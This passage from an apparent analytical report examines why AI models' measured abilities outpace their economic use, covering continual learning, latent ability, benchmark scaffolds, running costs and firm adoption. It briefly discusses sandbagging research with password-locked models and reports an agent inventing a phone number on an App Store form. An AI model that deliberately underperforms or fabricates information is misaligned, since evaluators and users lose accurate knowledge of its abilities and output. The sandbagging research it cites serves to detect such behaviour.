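Notes leave the model unchanged. Developers could instead train the model on the feedback it receives at work, which is closer to how an employee learns. The start-up Trajectory sells such a service. According to Inc. Russia, customers connect an open-source model to their work applications, and Trajectory's platform collects data on the model's performance and retrains it. Trajectory recently raised $45 million, and its clients include the legal AI company Harvey. Inc. Russia gives no measurements of whether the retrained models do better work, and the funding isn't evidence that they do.

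Retraining can also make a model forget, because changing its parameters to store something new may overwrite what it learned earlier. In October 2026 Google Research described a method for avoiding this, which Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* explains. While in use, the model holds new information in short-term memory. During a scheduled offline phase, it moves that information into fresh parameters and then practises on examples it has generated itself. In one experiment, a model learned several new languages in turn with almost no loss of the earlier ones. These are research results, and learning a language from supplied text is very different from learning what a particular client wants.

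The best measured result on real industrial data comes from models that predict when machines need maintenance, not from language models. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied these models using five years of Bosch data on 25 product configurations. Methods that learned each new configuration without forgetting the old ones lowered cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. But machine failures give a maintenance model a much clearer signal than a model gets when writing an article.

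By late 2026 there was decent evidence that memory helps agents on benchmarks, but hardly any that it helps language models in real jobs. Patel had predicted roughly this in a December 2025 update for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He expected AI companies to release an early form of continual learning in 2026, with human-level learning perhaps taking another five to ten years. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) adds his point that companies were paying for special training environments to teach models to use a web browser or Excel. He argued that people don't need to rehearse every program they might use, so this spending suggests that models still can't learn such things on the job.

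### Which context should come quickly

Models will probably get the context stored in files before other kinds. They are already improving quickly at searching messy records, so the remaining delay will depend mostly on how long firms take to connect their data and how much that costs.

Context in people's heads will probably take longer, because somebody has to notice that it matters and say it. Agents can ask questions and store the answers in memory, so that nobody has to repeat them. Every firm has to do this for itself, but notes that work across models would save it from starting again with each new release. Zvi Mowshowitz, replying to Patel in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, says that once he has worked out how to get AI to do something, the problem stays solved. This should often hold for routine work, where the same explanation keeps applying.

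AI should take longest to acquire the feel for a job that comes from months of practice. The forecasts range from 2028 to the mid-2030s and rest more on judgement than on any measured trend. Progress will probably vary by job, because models learn less than people from each example. An agent that handles a thousand refunds a day will get far more feedback than one that looks after a few important clients.

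## Ability that ordinary use does not bring out

A model may fail at a job it is able to do because the prompt left something out, the software around the model (its scaffold) lacked a tool, or the test ended too early. Some people therefore suspect that current models could already do much more paid work, but that users, scaffolds and tests fail to bring out the ability. Researchers call such ability latent and the effort to bring it out elicitation.

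Poor prompts and tools are the most common reason a model doesn't show an ability it has. An agent can't redraw a floor plan on a computer without a drawing program, even if it could use one well. The model may also run out of its budget of time or tokens, the fragments of words by which AI companies measure and price use. Some abilities may appear only after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular kind of work. Lastly, a model might be sandbagging, which means deliberately performing worse than it can.

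A user can install a program or raise a spending limit in minutes, while fine-tuning takes suitable examples and someone who knows how to train a model on them. Sandbagging mainly worries people who test models for dangerous abilities. It is unlikely to explain the economic gap, because developers train models to succeed at commercial work and the typical failures look like ordinary incompetence. But the failures of a model that held back skilfully would look the same, so failures alone can't rule out sandbagging.

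### Two rebuilds of the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index at first ran most models in two scaffolds of its own. According to Brand and Burnham, models had one hour for each project and little of the relevant software installed. One scaffold was a Linux desktop, which can't run Photoshop or the 3D design program Fusion 360. The other gave models a command line and steered them towards a fixed set of media generators. Models usually made videos with the generator Veo 3, so the videos had Veo's problems with lettering.

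Brand and Burnham thought this set-up probably understated what the models could do. The developers then installed more software and extended the time limit considerably, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%. The lack of time and software had therefore not lowered scores much, at least for a model of that strength.

The second rebuild, for the July 2026 results, went further. The Center for AI Safety ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, the coding agents that the two companies maintain for their customers. It added a tool that lets a model take a screenshot, click or type, and look again. Each model had a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, a powerful graphics processor when needed, and a setting for extended reasoning. The center also added a critic agent, which it says improved results, but it does not say by how much.

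The models and the set-up changed at the same time, so the results only partly show how much each contributed to the rise from 4.2% to 15.8%. Opus 4.6 completed ten projects in an older scaffold and Opus 4.8 completed 20 in the new set-up, and either the model or the set-up could explain that doubling. Fable 5 then completed 38 with the same coding agent as Opus 4.8 and the same kind of critic. Its spending cap was three times as high, but mainly because its tokens cost more, so most of the increase from 20 to 38 probably came from the model.

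The center would have to run an old model in the new set-up and a new model in the old one to separate how much of the rest came from the model and how much from the set-up. Even then, the two shares might not add up to the whole, because a strong model may gain more from a screen and a critic than a weak one.

Other benchmarks may understate ability too. APEX-Agents, the test with the untidy office files, gives the agent 79 tools to manage, many of which merely repackage well-known programming libraries. Brand and Burnham suspect that models would do better using the libraries directly, and that a plain coding agent would beat the official scaffold. They haven't tested this, but on the Continual Learning Exam the same six models scored two thirds higher on average in one scaffold than in another.

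### Tests that let people help

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) mainly argues that benchmarks can both overstate and understate ability. They overstate it because developers can train for any task that is precise enough to score automatically. They understate it when an agent that could do the task is stopped by a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out), a limit on how often it may contact a service, or a button that doesn't respond properly. Benchmarks also report averages over hundreds of runs, so each run has to be cheap. Measuring the most an agent can achieve requires a few well-funded attempts instead.

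Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend "open-world evaluations", in which researchers give an agent one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting. The researchers help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, record each intervention, and read the logs closely. However, other groups can't reproduce the runs exactly, and there are too few runs to rank models.

For their own first test, the researchers had an agent build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program they left almost unmodified. In about 45 minutes it wrote a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, filled in Apple's forms and submitted everything. Apple took ten days to decide, and the app is now in the store.

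People stepped in five times, four of them for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability. For instance, Apple blocks software from approving its two-factor login prompts, and OpenClaw crashed once. In the remaining case, the agent couldn't find login details it already had. A conventional benchmark would have had to remove the other four obstacles in advance or count them against the agent.

The logs and the app also contained faults that a pass-or-fail result would not have shown. When Apple asked for a phone number, the agent made one up. The app's sound switch does nothing, and its App Store screenshots have formatting errors. Apple still approved the app, so its approval is weak evidence of quality.

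This is decent evidence of latent ability, because a model already on sale did a bureaucratic job that few people would have given it. It also shows why such ability stays latent. People spent about eight hours preparing the computer, accounts and permissions, roughly ten times as long as the agent needed to make and submit the app. Somebody who wanted one simple app would have little reason to do this, but most of the preparation carries over, so it would be worthwhile for somebody who wanted hundreds. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warned Apple four weeks before they published.

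More effort doesn't always bring out professional quality. Kapoor and colleagues also discuss an experiment in which Anthropic spent about $20,000 and two weeks having Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. The compiler passed 99% of a demanding test suite and could compile the Linux kernel. But the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those that GCC, a standard compiler, produces with its optimisations switched off. Once the compiler reached around 100,000 lines of code, bug fixes also began to break features that had worked.

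### What earlier research found

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson, Jean-Stanislas Denain and colleagues reviewed published results on prompting methods, tools, scaffolds and similar techniques for bringing out latent ability. To compare the techniques, they estimated how much more computing power a developer would have to spend on training to get the same improvement. For most techniques the estimate was more than five times as much, and for some it was more than 20 times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

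These estimates are now mainly of historical interest because developers have since built many such techniques, including tool use and step-by-step reasoning, into their products. Ordinary users therefore already get gains they would have missed in 2023. The figures don't show how much untapped ability remains in the models of late 2026.

A researcher who fails to get a model to show an ability usually can't tell whether the model has it. Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) by using models whose abilities they knew. They trained each model to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the full ability without the password. Fine-tuning was less reliable without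 good demonstrations, which might be impossible to get if a model were better at the task than any person.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere found that a single correct demonstration brought out the full performance of models that others had trained to underperform. The same treatment sometimes also improved models that had nothing to hide, which is a false alarm for an investigator looking for sandbagging. But it is good news for employers, because an ordinary model can sometimes do noticeably better with just one example.

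Both studies used abilities that the models definitely had. Neither shows how many unused abilities an ordinary model has, and a few demonstrations might not help a model that never learned the task.

### The capability overhang

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines a capability overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical people use them. To estimate it, OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working towards an answer. Among ChatGPT Plus subscribers, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. OpenAI's own employees averaged 15 times as many as the median subscriber. Even among people who used ChatGPT every month through an employer's Enterprise plan, 19% had never tried its data analysis and 14% had never used a reasoning model.

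Firms differ in the same way. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* compares the 10% of business customers that use AI most intensively with the middle 10%. Both groups had access to the same models, but the top firms generated 2.6 times as many output tokens per active user in January 2026 and 8.3 times as many by June. The top firms also connected AI to their own data and tools more often. In an earlier edition, *Introducing B2B Signals*, the gap was 3.5-fold, and the number of messages explained only 36% of it. The rest came from longer and more complex use.

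These figures show that people use AI very unequally, which is a weaker claim than OpenAI's. OpenAI defines an overhang as a gap between ability and use, but its data compare some people's use with other people's. It concedes that its measure is an imperfect proxy because it doesn't capture what the tools could do at their best. The comparison is also bound to show a gap, because OpenAI selects the heaviest users by how much they use AI.

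Lighter users aren't necessarily missing anything, even when the gap is large. At OpenAI in October 2026, the researcher at the 90th percentile used about $23,000 worth of AI a day at list prices, nearly ten times the median researcher's $2,400. These researchers almost certainly knew what the models could do. Some of the heavier users presumably had work that suited agents better.

Tokens are also a poor measure of useful work. In the App Store test, about $975 of the $1,000 bill went on checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent found a cheaper way to check, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. A token count would make the earlier, wasteful method look like the more advanced use of AI. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* makes a similar criticism, that OpenAI equates heavy use of reasoning with productivity.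 OpenAI accepts that a short answer can be very valuable and a long one nearly worthless.

OpenAI also has an obvious interest in the claim. George Osborne, a former British finance minister, runs OpenAI for Countries, which arranges partnerships with governments. In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, Osborne (2026) warned that countries risk falling behind in ways that are hard to reverse, and announced an expansion of the programme. OpenAI's *AI for human agency* also says that heavier use can help people produce more economically valuable work, which token counts can't establish. heise online points out that more use would mainly benefit OpenAI. The claim may still be true, but OpenAI chose the measure, holds the data and sells the proposed solution.

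The individual cases are more persuasive than the ratios. In one, a Dutch doctor with about 4,300 patients set up versions of ChatGPT that draft replies from national guidelines. OpenAI says this saves her an estimated third of her time. Any other doctor with a subscription could presumably do the same. But she still reviews and personalises each reply, so even this skilled use of ChatGPT assists her work rather than automating it.

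### Latent ability or no ability

A model's success is better evidence about its ability than its failure. If it does a job once without hidden help, it has at least some ability to do it. If it fails, the only problem may have been the prompt, scaffold or budget, and a believer in latent ability can always propose a better one. To be testable, the latent-ability hypothesis has to predict that an unchanged model will do much better with better tools or a few examples, and that skilled users with generous budgets will rarely see it fail.

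OpenAI's research organisation is a good place to check the second prediction because its staff know the models as well as anybody, spend freely on them and have strong reasons to make them work. Yet by OpenAI's estimate, agents there failed more than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026. Unskilled use and small budgets can't explain many of those failures. But the staff's habits are still changing. The median researcher's daily use rose by 62% in a single month, and some of the year's improvement in success rates may have come from learning to use agents better.

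Money didn't help in a 2026 test of open-ended research either. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars for models and computing. The papers' original authors reviewed both attempts and rejected them. Each agent left more than half of its model budget unspent, although it could monitor its spending and had instructions to use the full amount.

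Those agents also had AI critics, which raised many of the objections that human experts later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. A critic can improve a freelance project when the solution is more work on the same file. These agents needed to abandon a weak line of research and start a better one, and they never did. This suggests that they lacked the ability, but the evidence is limited because there were only two papers and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them.

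Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, again found that no model met Epoch AI's standard for employees, although the two new models in the title lead the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's staff evaluate AI for a living, so they are unlikely to have set the models up carelessly.

The strongest argument against models having much hidden ability is that somebody would already have profited from it. Clients paid about $600 on average for the projects in the Remote Labor Index. If current models could do most of these projects for much less, freelancers could multiply their incomes by setting the models up properly, and start-ups would compete to do the setup for them.

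Eliciting this ability might take a while, partly because the person who knows how a ring's prongs should look seldom knows how to configure an agent. New models also come out every few months, so a scaffold built around one model's weaknesses may be obsolete by the time it works well. And rivals can copy a good method once they see it. Elicitation advanced fastest in programming, which had fewer of these problems because the people building the tools were themselves expert programmers.

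Other trades now seem to be following software. OpenAI reports that between February and June 2026, weekly users of its Codex agent at business customers grew 108-fold in legal departments and 41-fold in sales, but only fivefold among engineers. OpenAI publishes only the multiples, so the legal figure may reflect growth from very few users to a modest number. Still, this pattern is what we would expect if incentives bring out AI's ability, with a delay of a year or two outside software.

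Latent ability therefore probably explains much of why the most skilled users get more from the same model than typical firms do, but much less of why even those users fall short of full automation.

### Why the gap could close suddenly

If models lack an ability, developers have to train better models, and the trends in earlier sections suggest roughly how long that takes. If models already have the ability, a better scaffold or a few good examples may be enough to bring it out. The company that sells an agent can send such an improvement to every customer in one update, without a new data centre or a long training run.

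Gains from elicitation can also come in jumps because tools depend on one another. To model a ring, an agent must run the design program, see the result and notice what is wrong with it. An agent that can run the program but can't see the screen may fail nearly every time, and so may one that sees the screen but never checks its own work. Adding the last missing piece could therefore raise success rates steeply, after a long period in which each improvement seemed to make no difference.

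The World Wide Web spread this way. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes how it quickly went from an obscure technical standard to a household name because offices and homes already had computers, many with modems, and the telephone network already connected them. The essay makes the comparison with AI's supply of chips and data, but the same reasoning applies to hidden abilities. Most office work already happens on computers, and hundreds of millions of people already use a chatbot every week.

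A sudden gain of this kind would be limited. Even if every firm used agents as well as OpenAI's researchers do, agents would still fail at many tasks that take a few hours, and firms would still need time to reorganise around the tasks where agents succeed. But a firm whose executives use AI for an hour and a half a week is far from that limit. The clearest early sign of such a gain would be an old model scoring far higher in a new scaffold. Evaluators could look for this by rerunning one or two older models each time they rebuild a test.

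## What headline results cost to run

Evaluators can often get better results from a model by spending more on each task, and some of the best-known AI results cost hundreds or thousands of dollars per problem. Employers have little reason to use a model this way until it costs less than paying a person. Running costs could therefore explain some of the delay between a record result and everyday use.

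### How extra computation raises scores

A model can use more computation on a problem by writing more before it answers. It tries an approach, reaches a contradiction and starts again. AI companies charge for every token of this reasoning. A developer can also run many separate attempts at once and choose among them.

If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, twenty attempts will include at least one success 88% of the time, at twenty times the cost. The user benefits only if somebody can pick out a successful one, because choosing at random would leave the success rate at 10%.

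Choosing among an AI's many attempts at a proof costs almost nothing in Lean, because the program rejects every faulty proof. When the answer is a single number, the developer can take the most common one, which works if the wrong attempts give different answers. That method doesn't work for choosing among twenty engagement rings, so somebody who knows jewellery would have to inspect them all.

An AI judge could do the inspecting, but existing judges may be too lenient to save much work. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge accepted nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's freelance projects as people did. At most about 35% of the projects it accepted were ones people also accepted, so a client would still have to check each one.

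Proofs in ordinary prose take a lot of work to check too. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project in which 30 expert referees reviewed 39 AI submissions, with two or three assigned to each. The organisers would have to repeat that effort for every new system. Using Lean avoids it but makes more work for the model. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on.

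### What the records cost

In December 2024 OpenAI's model o3 became famous for its score on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of its high-computation setting at about $3,000 per task. In 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the original version of the benchmark for $0.52 per task, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. That is nearly 6,000 times cheaper. But developers had good reason to train for such a well-known benchmark, so the cost of ordinary work has probably fallen less.

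Contest results give a better idea of how long a model ran than of how much it cost to run. OpenAI's 2025 olympiad model kept to the contestants' nine hours, but a time limit doesn't restrict how many copies of a model can run at once, so nine hours could cost very little or a great deal.

Epoch AI has published much fuller accounts of the cost of attempting open mathematical problems. In September 2026 it released FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark of 68 conjectures that Thomas Bloom considered the most interesting and difficult Erdős problems still open that August. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, and the attempt ends at $300 or 72 hours. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. Four other models solved none.

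Epoch also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the software around the model. These attempts brought the number of solved problems to five. The computing for all attempts cost over $220,000.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
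| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

The successful attempts together cost about $4,600, or 2% of the total. Nearly all the rest went to attempts that found nothing. Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures, two to five at each, and solved none. The calculation with twenty independent attempts is therefore too optimistic for hard problems, where a model that fails once will often fail every time.

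Even a careful evaluator can get the costs wrong. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software priced Astra's tokens at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which were about half as high. As a result, failed attempts in the benchmark run cost $545 to $572 each. When Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs, they removed a third solution from the official score because it had cost $405.

A company that published only the cost of its successful attempts could make results like these look nearly fifty times cheaper than they were. The mathematician Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that people announce AI's successes in mathematics but not its failures, and often don't disclose the number of attempts or the computing used. When OpenAI announced ten results from Astra that August, it acknowledged that the model had failed on other major problems, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra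 Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that the company didn't disclose how many or what the failures had cost.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October. Many of the solutions were in OpenAI's October release, which came from a different, unreleased model, so Epoch's spending on Astra does not indicate what those solutions cost.

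### The cost of an accepted result

An employer pays for failed attempts as well as successful ones. Suppose a firm gives an AI 100 projects, spends $50 on running it and $10 on checking the work each time, and accepts 20 of the results. It has spent $6,000, or $300 for each result it can use. In general,

cost per accepted result = (run cost + checking cost) / success rate.

On FrontierMath Erdős, checking is nearly free, so the cost is $300 divided by 3%, or about $10,000 per solved problem. Adamczewski and Bloom think this "may be considered modest" for an important open problem. Most of that cost comes from not knowing which problems the model can solve. If a mathematician knew in advance that Astra could solve problem 74, the cost would fall to about $160, the average over its six successes.

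For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety published spending caps, which give an upper limit on running costs:

| Model | Cap per project | Automation rate | Most that running could cost per accepted project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | $150 | 15.8% | about $950 |
| GPT-5.5 | $50 | 6.3% | about $800 |
| Opus 4.8 | $50 | 8.3% | about $600 |

Brand and Burnham note that the professionals charged about $600 on average. Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8, but each accepted project may have cost more.

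The actual costs are lower, because the center chose caps that most projects wouldn't reach. Fable 5 would match the human price if it spent about $95 per project on average, not counting the cost of checking its work. That is also the most a client should pay to try the AI first if a failure means hiring a professional anyway, because a 15.8% chance of saving $600 is worth about $95.

Checking the AI's work adds little to the cost if a client works as fast as the index's judges. An 11.4-minute judgement costs about $4 at the roughly $21 an hour that the freelancers earned. A client would have to examine more than six projects for every one worth accepting, which brings the cost of checking to $25 per accepted project. But the judges could compare the AI's work with a professional's finished version, which a real client wouldn't have.

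The projects that AI completes may also be cheaper than average. The six that Manus completed in October 2025 were worth about $287 each, less than half the average for all projects. If the projects Fable 5 completed were similar, its $950 cap would be more than three times the freelancers' price. The cap and the average price aren't enough to show whether Fable 5 was cheaper than the freelancers, but its cost was at least in the same range.

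### Why long tasks cost more

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord compared agents with programmers by hourly cost, dividing the cost of running an agent on a task by the hours the task takes a person. Using a chart that METR published with GPT-5, he found that each agent's hourly cost was lowest at some intermediate task length. Beyond that length, extra spending produced smaller and smaller increases in the length of task the agent could do.

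At their cheapest, the agents cost from $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 an hour for a human programmer. The agents cost much more near the limit of their ability. Grok 4's cost rose to $13 an hour, GPT-5's to $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3's to $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half. The agents also failed half the tasks at that limit, which doubles the cost of each success.

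Ord concluded that practical use would increasingly lag behind METR's time horizons. His evidence for high costs at the limit is reasonable, but his evidence that the lag will keep growing is weak, because he had data for only a few models and didn't plot their costs against their release dates. He also warned that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and may have been several times too high.

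For long tasks, reliability matters more than price. In Ord's half-life model, an agent's chance of success halves with each fixed increase in task length, called its half-life. If a failed agent has to start over, each added half-life also doubles its cost per success relative to a human's. An agent that costs a tenth as much per hour as a person would therefore lose its cost advantage once tasks reach 3.3 half-lives.

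Making that agent ten times cheaper would raise the limit to 6.6 half-lives, and doubling its half-life would make tasks of the same length affordable. METR's horizons have been doubling about every four months, whereas a tenfold fall in price has usually taken a year or more. Better reliability should therefore make long tasks affordable sooner than cheaper computing will. Saving intermediate results would also help, because a failure would then waste only part of the work.

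### Falling prices and rising bills

Gundlach and colleagues tracked what it cost to reach a given benchmark score between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the tokens a model used by the price per token, so their figures include the cost of newer models' long reasoning. The cost of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year on tests of science and competition mathematics. They estimate that better algorithms accounted for about a threefold fall, and cheaper hardware and stronger competition between sellers for the rest.

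The evidence of falling costs is much weaker for programming. Gundlach and colleagues' best estimate is that costs on SWE-bench Verified fell 4.7-fold a year, but they had only 13 data points, and the 90% interval runs from a 32-fold annual fall to an annual increase of nearly half. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

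Meanwhile, running whichever model held the record became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. Both trends can hold because developers spend the savings on larger models and longer reasoning to set new records. When Gundlach and colleagues held cost fixed, scores on GPQA-Diamond improved about half as fast as they did without that adjustment. On SWE-bench Verified and the mathematics test, the leading models improved only 12% to 14% faster than a cost-adjusted group. Higher spending thus explains much of the progress on science questions but little of it in programming or mathematics.

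Other estimates of the price trend disagree widely. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses an index of list prices per token, adjusted for the ability of the models on sale. The index fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with no fall after January 2026. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

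Emberson and Roodman track the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models. Emberson and Roodman's approach is closer to what a cost-conscious firm would pay, because an employer can switch to the cheapest model that does the job. But firms that find switching difficult may see savings closer to those Zhu's index shows.

Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, which would be the most useful figure for an employer. The August version of *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) claimed that this price had stopped falling because reasoning models used so many more tokens. Zhu withdrew the claim in November. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which the August version had applied to earlier months. Every estimate in the revised version is compatible with either a rise or a fall.

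Fortune (2026) reported in September that US businesses using the spending platform Ramp paid 68 cents per million tokens, down from $1.15 in March. Some of that drop probably came from firms choosing cheaper models, since the most advanced models' share of use fell from 53% to 45% within about a month.

Total spending on AI can rise even as each task gets cheaper. Fortune reported in June 2026 that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, although the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023. The economist Torsten Slok explained that companies respond to cheaper tokens by running more agents and automating more workflows. A growing AI bill is therefore poor evidence that AI is becoming too expensive for individual tasks.

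### When waiting matters

AI is already fast enough for work like the Erdős problems and the Remote Labor Index projects. Astra took less than a day on most of the Erdős problems it solved, and the proofs weren't urgent. On the Remote Labor Index, an agent had at most a day per project, while a freelancer would normally spread the average project over several days.

Delay matters much more when a person has to wait for each reply. A customer on the telephone won't wait an hour for a better answer. A design that takes the AI a night is convenient if the client accepts the first version, but ten rounds of revision would take ten days. For such work, a firm may have to use a faster setting with less reasoning and accept more mistakes.

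Running attempts in parallel avoids some of the delay. If an agent has a one-in-three chance of success and each attempt takes 20 hours, three attempts in a row could take 60 hours, while three at once take 20 hours at the same cost. Long reasoning is harder to speed up because each step depends on the one before. Faster service from the same model can cost more. Gundlach and colleagues used the cheapest provider for each model, so a firm that needs quick answers may have to pay more than the prices they used.

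### Months or years

How long cost delays automation depends on how expensive AI is when it first becomes able to do a task, and on how fast the price then falls. The table shows how long it would take AI to match a constant human price:

| Initial cost of an accepted result | Cost falls tenfold a year | Cost falls fivefold a year | Cost falls 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the human price | 4 months | 5 months | 16 months |
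| 10 times | 1 year | 17 months | 4.5 years |
| 100 times | 2 years | 34 months | 9 years |

Fable 5's upper cost limit on the Remote Labor Index was about 1.6 times the average human price. If AI prices keep falling at the rates Gundlach and colleagues found, that gap would close in two to four months. Even if they fell only 40% a year, it would close in about 11 months. Based on average prices, cost would therefore delay automation of the freelance projects AI can already do by months at most. Cost doesn't explain the other 84% of projects, where the AI's work wasn't good enough at any price the center was willing to pay.

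Cost could delay abilities that depend on a very large search, or on many agents working all day, by one to three years. In October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day, which is more than most employees earn in a week. If the price fell five- to tenfold in a year, the same use would cost $240 to $480 a day. Some firms would pay that for a senior programmer, but few would for an ordinary office worker.

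## Fitting AI into firms

Even when a capable model costs less than an employee, a firm usually can't give it a step of the work straight away. For example, a wholesaler of medical equipment might want an AI agent to answer requests for quotes. The agent can write a quote in a minute, but the wholesaler may need months to organize its prices and change office routines designed for a person writing the quotes. Such delays are common with new technologies, and with electricity in factories the delay lasted almost four decades.

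### From a capable model to a working process

The wholesaler would have to start with its data. Nuthalapati (2026) writes in *The AI Race Is No Longer About Better Models* that AI projects typically find one customer listed three times under slightly different names, outdated prices, and departments that each keep their own version of the records. He cites research by the consultancy Gartner in which 63% of companies either didn't manage their data the way AI needs or weren't sure whether they did. A good model can often notice that three records describe the same customer. But if two price lists conflict and nobody wrote down which one applies, somebody at the firm has to decide.

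The agent also needs access to customer records and the email system. Each permission makes it more useful but increases the harm that a mistake or a hacker could do. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026), an Axios report on executives' experiences, says that security worries are leading companies to put off major changes. Banks, for example, fear hacks and having to pay when a rogue agent buys something a customer didn't want.

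Next, the wholesaler has to redesign the process. Suppose each quote takes an hour to write and then waits three days for a manager to approve the discount. If the agent cuts the writing time to a minute, the customer still waits three days. To gain much, the wholesaler would have to change the approval rule, perhaps by letting the agent send standard quotes within fixed limits.

The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #2* describes a randomised trial that gave AI tools to some of 7,137 knowledge workers at 66 companies for six months, while leaving the firms' processes unchanged. In the second half, active users spent about two hours less on email each week and worked less outside office hours. The researchers found no clear sign that the saved time went into other tasks or that work patterns changed. This makes sense, because an employee can decide alone to write emails faster but needs colleagues'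 agreement to change how a team works.

The staff who used to write quotes must also learn which requests to give the agent and how to spot a bad answer, and the firm must find them other work.

Finally, the wholesaler has to find out whether any of this helped. A call centre already counts the problems it resolves, so researchers could show that an AI assistant raised the number per hour by 14% to 15%. Most office work has no such count. The Decoder cites a Deloitte survey in which 60% of executives measured productivity by signs of activity, such as emails sent. An agent will raise the number of quotes whether or not customers order more, so counting quotes won't show whether it helped. One executive at a dinner that Peck attended had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what the company had got for it. Some of the nine in ten executives who reported no effect from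 AI may have had no way to detect one.

### Electric motors in factories built for steam

The economist Paul David popularised the comparison with electricity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when computers seemed to be doing little for productivity. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling, and belts connected them to rows of machines below. Devine (1983) explains in *From Shafts to Wires* that the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and that one breakdown could stop a whole room.

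Factories began using electric motors in 1883, but the first ones replaced only the steam engine and left the shafts and belts in place. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms. Later, factories divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. Eventually they gave each machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. Owners could then place machines in the order the work required, and put up cheaper buildings because the machines no longer had to be close to a central engine.

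David's later essay, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), reports that electricity drove about 5% of US factory machinery (measured by power) in 1899, 11% in 1904, and more than 50% only in the 1920s. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) reports a rise from 10% to 80% between 1900 and 1930. According to the index Devine uses, manufacturing output per hour grew by 28% in the 20 years to 1919 and by 72% in the next ten. David found that the productivity surge was strongly associated with the move to unit drive.

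His figures for computers suggest a shorter delay:

| | Electricity in US factories | Computers in the US economy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1881, first central power stations | 1971, microprocessor |
| Share reaches about 5% | 1899, of power for machinery | 1985, of services from business equipment |
| Productivity growth picks up | 1919 | about 1997 |
| Delay | 38 years | 26 years |

Factory owners were responsible for only part of the 38-year delay. Before 1885, most motors had less than one horsepower, and in the early 1890s steam was still cheaper for large plants. David thinks the main components of a general electricity supply were ready only around 1902 or 1903. The delay was 16 years if counted from 1903. Electricity's real price fell by 1.3% a year in the decade to 1902, then by 6.8% a year over the next decade and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. The cost of a given level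 of AI performance has fallen far faster, so firms will probably spend much less time waiting for AI to become affordable.

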